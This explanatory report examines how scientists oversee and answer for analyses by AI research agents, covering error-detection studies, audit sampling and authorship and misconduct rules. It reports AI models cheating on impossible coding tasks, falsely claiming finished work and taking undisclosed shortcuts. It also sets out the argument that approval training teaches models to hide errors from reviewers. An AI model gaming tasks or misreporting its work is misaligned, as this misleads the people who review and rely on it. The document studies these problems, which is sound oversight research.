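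Other systems write faster than JFC. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that the Fully Automated Research System (FARS) wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours.

### Do better displays help people find errors?

Designers could try to present an agent's work so that its errors stand out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

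They began by watching people use the agent's standard display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

The researchers then had people judge finished answers with the help of a summary. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a text that linked to the evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what a correct answer required plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart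 may have done worst because it showed a sensible sequence of steps without showing the mistake inside one of them.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record and compared this display with the standard one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages they report.

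| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when recognising a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster but no better at finding errors. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because nobody using the new display rejected a correct answer. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people who accepted a wrong answer with the new display were more confident than those who recognised that an answer was wrong.

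The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. A plausible reason for that rise, though, is that the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. JFC's approval checklist also shows the results of the agents' own tests, so a row of passes could reassure a physicist without adding independent evidence.

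Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment were wrong, which probably kept people alert. An expert who reviews a good system might see one wrong answer in fifty. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The experiment did not test this, but if Passi and Singh are right, people would recognise a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than the 13 of 24 recognised in the experiment.

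### When scientists review agents' analyses

Experiments with scientific work are rarer. The planted-error test by Queen and colleagues is encouraging for reviewers' workload. Assuming everyone used the full hour allowed, people with the audit agent found about 3.5 planted errors per hour, compared with 0.25 for people without it. But the 0.25 figure reflects only one error found, and people with the agent also reported 19 problems that matched no planted error, which someone would have to investigate.

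Experts do not always agree on what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three human reviewers checked 40 analyses by AI agents for major methodological errors. The average pass rate was 69%, and the agreement coefficient was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict on only about 60% of the analyses. If a laboratory assigns one expert to each analysis, the verdict will depend a good deal on which expert it chooses. Analyses with opposite conclusions also passed, so a pass meant only that the method was defensible and did not show that the answer was right.

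### Automation bias and loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying close attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, then makes them miss faults. Because the agents do the work, people also practise it less and gradually lose the skill needed to recognise faults. Better agents make this worse, since people get less practice and step in only for the rare, difficult cases. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983.

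Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The evidence for automation bias is fairly good, because people in controlled studies accept wrong output. But the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues lasted only an hour per person, so they cannot show whether people get worse at catching errors as they keep using a system.

The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and software developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Neither shows that scientists who supervise data analyses lose the ability to do them. A proper test would measure scientists' skill at analysis before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the analysis themselves.

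In the opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry most about young scientists, who may never learn to notice when something is wrong. An experienced chemist can tell from the feel of a pipette, but a student who has only watched a robot may not. The worry is plausible, but their main case shows only why expertise matters, not that anybody had lost it. In that case, an automated laboratory at Berkeley called A-Lab claimed in 2023 to have made 41 new compounds in under three weeks. According to da Silva and colleagues, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was truly new, and Nature later published a correction.

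Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a complicated plan. That is a good answer for agents that delete files or spend money. It is weaker for a finished data analysis, which an expert can read at leisure if the laboratory allows the time.

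A survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by da Silva and colleagues, gives some support to the objection. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% to 62%, while the share worried about invented output rose from 51% to 64%. Researchers as a group did not become less worried as more of them used AI, although worried researchers do not necessarily check AI output more.

If experts do lose skill, review will become slower as well as less accurate. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory where an agent had to find the moments when a walking fruit fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked such work by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. Anyone who knows that these alternate in a walking fly can see at a glance whether the data are badly wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video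 frame, an error that can arise because some programming languages count from 0 and others from 1.

A quick look at a result can miss a mistake in how the agent reached it. In another task in the same laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method.

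### Does training hide errors from reviewers?

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of model output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve work too easily and developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality, models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related argument about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In their view, training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers have not learned to look for.

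As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents make 100 errors in a set of analyses and a reviewer would notice 80 of them. Training then removes 90% of the noticeable errors but only 10% of the others, so 8 noticeable and 18 hidden errors remain. The share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to about 31%. Yet the results are no worse, because 18 errors get past the reviewer instead of 20.

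The danger in this example comes from running more analyses. If the laboratory sees fewer errors, decides that the agents are reliable and runs ten times as many analyses, 180 errors will go undetected. Training would make each analysis worse only if it also taught agents to replace visible errors with hidden ones.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but they cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tests show that models misreport their work under some conditions, but they do not show that training on approval caused this or that a reviewer would have believed the claims.

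The argument is also stronger for AI safety than for a physics measurement. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that later experiments correct many errors in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. They fear that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A wrong cross section rarely has such consequences, though it can mislead physicists for years if nobody repeats the measurement.

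### Reviewing by risk

An expert who has time to review only a tenth of the output can choose the tenth most likely to be wrong. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test of this approach on an artificial database in which 15% of the records contained errors. A program ranked the records by a suspicion score that combined several checks. The top 10% of the list contained 64% of the errors, while a random 10% would contain about 10%.

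This is close to the best possible result, because when 15% of records are wrong, a tenth of the records can contain at most two thirds of the errors. But the errors belonged to seven types that the researchers had chosen in advance, such as wrong units and swapped labels. A ranking will probably do worse on mistakes that its checks don't cover.

Language models can also suggest where experts should look for errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%). An expert can check the roughly five flags per paper much faster than the whole text. However, the checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes planted in a separate test, so an expert who looked only at the flags would miss many errors.

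Several checkers together can catch more errors than one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, although he did not count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which he created by deleting information from the papers. An expert with limited time should therefore spend some of it looking for what is missing, such as a source of systematic uncertainty that the agents never considered.

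### AI Scientist Mission Control

Pal and Mueller extend this idea from single papers to a whole collection. Their display, AIMC, presents 103 of the FARS papers in linked charts. An expert can see how the papers score, which criticisms recur, which tend to occur together, and how all of this varies between fields and over time.

One chart suggests which papers to read first by plotting "novelty" against "impact". A paper's novelty is the average, over its keywords, of

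1 / frequency of the keyword in the collection

A keyword that occurs once contributes 1, and one that occurs 20 times contributes 0.05. Impact is the score an AI reviewer gave the paper.

Neither measure captures what its name suggests, since an unusual keyword is not necessarily a new idea and a referee's score does not measure a paper's effect on science. A more serious problem for finding errors is that the AI reviewer may miss a silent error and give the paper a good score, and the chart would then show the paper as promising. The scores also do little to distinguish the papers, since about three quarters of them fall between 5 and 6. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound. Domain experts have not yet evaluated AIMC, so there is no evidence that it helps them find mistakes.

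AIMC is more convincing as a way to find recurring faults. Low-scoring papers were more likely to have weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing. An expert who sees the same fault in 30 papers can change the agents' instructions once instead of commenting on each paper. Charts of a whole collection could also show patterns that are not visible in any single paper, such as Agent Laboratory's tendency to take the first four benchmarks on any list.

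### Training and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Experts would regularly do an analysis without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. They would also record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. This last measure would take particle physicists almost no extra effort. Before opening the agent's note, for example, they could estimate how many J/psi particles to expect.

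These proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and their effect on the review of scientific analyses is unknown. They also take up experts' already scarce time, so Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers dedicated hours and the authority to stop a run, as well as training.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the reviewer finds. This would test whether the other measures work and give a rough estimate of how well a particular expert recognises errors. If an expert finds 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73% (95% confidence interval). Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and somebody has to remove the planted ones before publication. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such tests to judge employees'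 performance.

### How many claims must a random audit check?

Experts also need to check some claims at random, because a ranking by risk cannot reveal the errors that it ranks as safe. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n claims contains at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 2% of claims are wrong, n is 148.3, so the expert must check 149 claims. If the expert recognises only half of the wrong claims, then 1% of claims are errors the expert would recognise, and the number to check rises to 299. Half is not especially pessimistic, because people in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers.

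| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks needed if the expert recognises every error | Checks needed if the expert recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

At an assumed ten minutes per claim, 149 checks take about 25 hours and 299 take about 50. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many claims the agents make, so 149 are enough for either 10,000 claims or a million. Experts can therefore keep pace with the agents by auditing a random sample, but not by reading every claim.

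An audit estimates how common errors are, but it leaves nearly all of them uncorrected. If an expert finds no errors in 149 claims, an error rate above 2% is unlikely, provided the expert would have recognised every error. If the expert misses half of all errors, the same result makes only rates above about 4% unlikely.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, and in data analysis they often do not. A wrong luminosity would have spoiled all 39 proton cross sections in the J/psi analysis. Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong because one analysis in fifty is wrong throughout. An expert who checked 149 claims from a single analysis would find no errors 98% of the time. To have the intended 95% chance of finding an error, the expert would have to check one claim from each of 149 analyses. At ten analyses a week, that takes 15 weeks, and by then other researchers may have built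 on the faulty analyses.

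## Who is accountable when an automated analysis is wrong?

Under nearly all current rules, authors are responsible for errors in their papers, even when an agent made the error and nobody noticed it. They seldom face punishment, because misconduct rules usually exempt honest mistakes. Critics object that this places all the responsibility on the people closest to the result, and argue that developers and institutions should share it.

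### Causing an error and answering for it

Suppose a chemist publishes a melting point that is 3 degrees too high because her thermometer was faulty. Although the thermometer caused the error, she has to explain it and ask the journal for a correction, because she published the number. Whether she deserves a sanction is a separate matter. She doesn't if she calibrated the thermometer as chemists normally do, but she may if she knew it was faulty and used it anyway.

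An agent causes errors in a stronger sense than a thermometer does, because it makes choices. Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate discretion over how to do a task, as well as the task itself. An agent that picks a luminosity or drops a variable makes a decision that a scientist would otherwise have made.

An AI system can make a decision in an analysis but cannot answer for it. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, list three conditions for being responsible for an outcome: some causal control over it, a moral or legal duty regarding it, and the capacity to bear responsibility at all. Accountability also requires a duty to explain one's part in the outcome and the possibility of reward or punishment. In their view, current AI systems do not meet these conditions because they are not moral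 agents.

There is also a more practical reason to hold a paper's authors accountable, whatever one's view of machine minds. The run ends long before an editor writes about an error, and by then the provider may have retired the model. An agent could draft the correction, but only the authors can withdraw their claim.

Resnik and colleagues also notice that all of an AI system's mistakes could pass as honest errors, whether it misread a table or invented one. Research rules separate honest errors from those that people make knowingly or recklessly, and these states of mind don't apply to an AI system. Any finding of misconduct therefore has to rest on what a person knew and did.

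### Authorship and disclosure

Medical journals have some of the most explicit rules on accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have contributed substantially to the work's design or to its data and their analysis, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The last condition means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy, even if the author was not at fault.

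Because a chatbot cannot make this promise, ICMJE bars it from authorship and holds humans responsible for any material produced with AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position on 13 February 2023 and added that authors are liable for any breach of publication ethics, even in parts that an AI tool produced (COPE, 2023). The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, reaffirmed in August 2026 that authors must be responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

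Read literally, ICMJE's four conditions for authorship could leave a paper produced by autonomous agents with no eligible author. The agents cannot be authors, and a person who typed a short prompt and approved the PDF may not have contributed substantially or reviewed anything critically. ICMJE does not accept general supervision of a research group as enough. The obvious solution is for someone to review the analysis closely enough to qualify.

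The conditions also assume that responsibility for a paper can be divided among people, and ICMJE expects each author to know which co-author is responsible for which part. Co-authors can rely on a colleague's fit partly because she signed the paper too, but nobody has specifically vouched for an agent's fit unless the authors make one of themselves responsible for it. ICMJE (2026) strengthened the rules somewhat in January by adding that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results.

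Disclosure rules differ more between fields. ICMJE asks authors to describe AI used for data analysis in the methods section, and under its *Use of AI by Authors*, new in January 2026, failure to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026), issued on 10 April 2026 by the editors of the *American Journal of Political Science*, is similarly broad and asks for disclosure of AI used in the manuscript and in any research behind it. By contrast, the American Astronomical Society's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* apply only to preparing the manuscript, so they do not cover an analysis by agents.

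The American Physical Society (APS), which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, previously allowed AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing. Its new policy, which Academic Jobs (2026) dates to 17 June 2026, also permits data analysis and scientific reasoning, which make up most of an agent's work in a run. According to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*, authors must disclose the tool and its version, the help it gave, the instructions it received, and how they verified its output.

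The last item is the most useful one for readers of an automated analysis, if authors answer it properly. A referee would learn little from the statement that the reviewing agents passed the analysis, even if it were true, and much more from a list of the plots and definitions that a named physicist inspected.

### The one-year ban

Physicists usually post a paper on arXiv, a public repository, before a journal accepts it. Under arXiv's code of conduct, each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were generated. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty on 14 May 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, according to his post, quoted by FlowingData (2026). Tay, a university librarian, lists what would count: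 references that do not exist, remarks by the AI that nobody deleted, and dummy numbers where the real results should be. Once the year is over, arXiv takes a banned author's new papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

This penalty applies to carelessness that leaves traces in the paper. A wrong luminosity isn't evidence of carelessness, since a physicist who checked the paper might have missed it too. The penalty therefore spares authors who checked nothing if their paper looks tidy, but authors who checked the physics thoroughly risk a ban if they overlooked a stray comment in an appendix. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts doubt anyone can police the rule at scale, even for invented references.

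### When an error becomes misconduct

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its revised research misconduct rule on 17 September 2024 in the Federal Register (2024). The rule covers biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Institutions must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. A particle-physics paper would normally fall under another funder's rules, but this rule shows how regulators define research misconduct.

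Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and does not include honest error. To find someone guilty of it, an institution must show that the person more likely than not committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice in doing so.

For work done by agents, the important word in the rule is "recklessly", which the previous version left undefined. It now means acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding *Guidance on State of Mind* (May 2026) makes this a demanding test. A scientist who should have taken more care was not reckless unless they knew of the risk under the particular circumstances.

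Two hypothetical biologists each publish measurements that an agent invented, and neither reads the files first. The first had caught the same system inventing data a month earlier. She knew of the risk and ignored it, so a finding of recklessness is plausible. The second had never seen it happen and assumed that the software worked, which was careless but would not by itself support a finding.

Most scientists are somewhere between the two, because they know that language models sometimes invent things but have not seen their own system do it. The guidance does not settle whether such general knowledge is enough. The definition also discourages laboratories from measuring how often their agents fabricate results, because they would have to act on what they learned, whereas without measuring they can plead ignorance. However, a laboratory that measured the rate and responded to it would have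 good evidence that it was not indifferent.

Many of the silent errors in agents' analyses would not reach this question. Using the wrong luminosity by mistake, for example, is a miscalculation and involves no fabrication or falsification. If someone alleges misconduct anyway, the institution has to consider any evidence of honest error. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (September 2025), which is also nonbinding, recommends checking whether the mistake occurred once or repeatedly, whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis, and whether the scientist took reasonable steps to correct the data.

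The first two checks could mislead investigators when an agent did the work. One fault in a shared script can appear in twenty papers and look like a pattern of conduct. An agent that tries several analyses and keeps the most favourable one will produce errors in a consistent direction without anyone intending it. Investigators would need to examine the agent's instructions and run record before inferring anything about the scientist.

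The scientist has a strong interest in keeping that record. Under the rule, it is evidence of misconduct to refuse to hand over records one claims to have, or to knowingly destroy them after learning of the allegations. The text in the eCFR, the official online collection of US regulations, also lets universities go beyond the federal definition and deal with other kinds of misconduct, which could include gross carelessness, under their own policies.

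### Guidelines and law in the European Union

Like the journals, the European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, state that researchers remain ultimately responsible for their scientific output and that an AI system is not an author. The guidelines, which are not binding, also ask research organisations to train their staff and keep track of how they use AI.

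The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, does little to determine who is accountable for a wrong result. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory that builds an analysis system for its own research could probably use this exemption, but a company that sells a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT could not, because it did not develop the model only for research. The company's duties under the Act cover matters such as documentation, copyright and safety, but not correcting a scientific paper.

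### Should the signing scientist carry all of it?

The case for holding scientists fully responsible begins with the fact that they choose whether to use an agent and which one, decide how far it works alone, and can refuse to publish what it produces. Readers cannot inspect the run, so they rely on the scientist's signature, which would mean little if authors could blame the software for errors. Resnik and colleagues worry about this defence, in which a researcher explains a questionable result by saying that "the system made that call".

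Passi and Singh object that the choice often exists in name only. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped, as the front of a car absorbs a crash to protect the passengers. They argue that overseeing an agent effectively requires adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it does, real control over it, and time to intervene. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", but Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

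Experiments support their factual premise by showing that attentive people often miss an agent's errors, even in short tasks. The objection also fits Resnik and colleagues' first condition, because a physicist who could not realistically have found an error had little control over it, although she did control whether to publish.

Physicists routinely sign papers that depend on detector simulations they could not verify alone. This is reasonable because other people built, tested and maintain the simulations, and will fix them if they turn out to be wrong. A rule that scientists shouldn't sign results they can't check is therefore too broad. It is convincing for a professor who ordered fifty analyses and read three, but less convincing for a doctoral student whose supervisor chose the system and set the deadline.

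Involving developers can also save time. In a hypothetical case, 200 laboratories use the same system for ten analyses a year each, and checking one easily misread convention takes half an hour per analysis. Together they spend 1,000 hours a year on it. If the developer could write an automatic test in 40 hours, leaving the problem to the laboratories would be wasteful. The same argument applies to any recurring fault that a developer can fix once.

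Developers should not necessarily answer for every result. They cannot know what each laboratory will measure, and an academic group that became liable for strangers' papers would probably stop releasing its code. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party can control. Passi and Singh want developers to make it easier to trace a final output to the work that produced it. They want organisations that use agents to require independent review, clear procedures for reporting failures and access to the relevant records after a failure.

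Separating the duty to answer for an error from blame for it resolves much of the dispute. The signing scientists should answer for every error and correct it, even when they are not at fault, because readers need someone to ask. Sanctions should depend on what a person knew and could have done. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers and institutions should have enforceable duties of their own. Passi and Singh have the better case, at least on developers, because the authorship and misconduct rules impose duties on authors, journals and research institutions but not on the companies that build the agents.

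### A wrong convention, from the first plan to the correction

Suppose a team measures a particle's cross section in a range that nobody has covered before. The range includes both ends of the detector, each 0.9 units wide, so the executor should divide by 1.8. It divides by 0.9 instead and gets a cross section of 4.4 nanobarns per GeV, when the correct value is 2.2. Every document uses 0.9 as the width, and the reviewing agents pass the work.

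The physicist responsible for human review reads the summary, sees that every checklist item has passed, and approves the analysis. The paper reports that collisions produce the particle twice as often as theory predicts. Two referees find the result interesting, and the journal publishes it. A year later, a student at another university finds the mistake.

| Party | What it owed | What current rules require | Where they are silent |
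|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nothing, because they cannot bear a duty | People must answer for their output | Whether an agent must flag a convention it is unsure of |
| Developer | A warning about known weaknesses, and tests for common conventions | Nothing in the authorship and misconduct rules | Whether to tell other users about the fault |
| Physicist | A check of the definitions before approving, and an honest account of what was checked | Answer for the paper, disclose the use of AI, help to correct errors | How much checking is enough |
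| University | Time and training for the physicist, and freedom to refuse approval | Deal with allegations of misconduct | How many analyses one person may approve |
| Journal | Competent review and a prompt correction | Publish a correction | Whether referees must see the code and trace |

The entries under "owed" are judgements about what each party could reasonably have done, and they go beyond present rules. The collaboration that recorded the data may have no part in this. CMS, for instance, releases its open data with a notice that neither CMS nor CERN endorses work others produce with the data.

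The physicist probably faces no sanction. Even if the US health rule applied, a wrong width would be an honest error. An arXiv ban would also be unlikely, unless the posted file still contained something like an agent's reminder to check the width later.

This remains true even if the physicist never opened the note, which seems too lenient. But she would then have trouble meeting ICMJE's second condition for authorship, since she neither wrote the paper nor reviewed it critically. Her clearest breach would be signing the paper as an author. If an agent had instead marked the width as doubtful and she had deleted the warning to make the discovery look firmer, that could support an allegation of falsification, because she would have known about the problem and concealed it.

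Someone also has to correct the published literature. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* calls for a correction notice and a new version, with the old one archived, when a miscalculation causes errors throughout a paper without changing its conclusions. If an honest error changes the conclusions substantially, the editor can retract the paper and republish a revised version, provided that the underlying science appears valid and the revision passes another review. The factor of two is an error of the second kind, because the corrected value agrees with theory and there is no longer a discovery to report. A physics journal would follow its own policy, but its editor would face much the same choice.

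ICMJE expects the corresponding author to be available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. To respond properly to a critique of the wrong width, the author has to find out whether it also affected other numbers, which is much easier with a provenance record.

The correction covers only one paper. If the executor took the width from a method document that other laboratories also use, those laboratories may have published the same factor-of-two error. The Office of Research Integrity recommends searching a scientist's other papers and grant applications when someone alleges misconduct, but a fault in shared instructions calls for searching other people's papers. The developer may be the only one who knows who those people are, and the authorship and misconduct rules do not require the developer to contact them.
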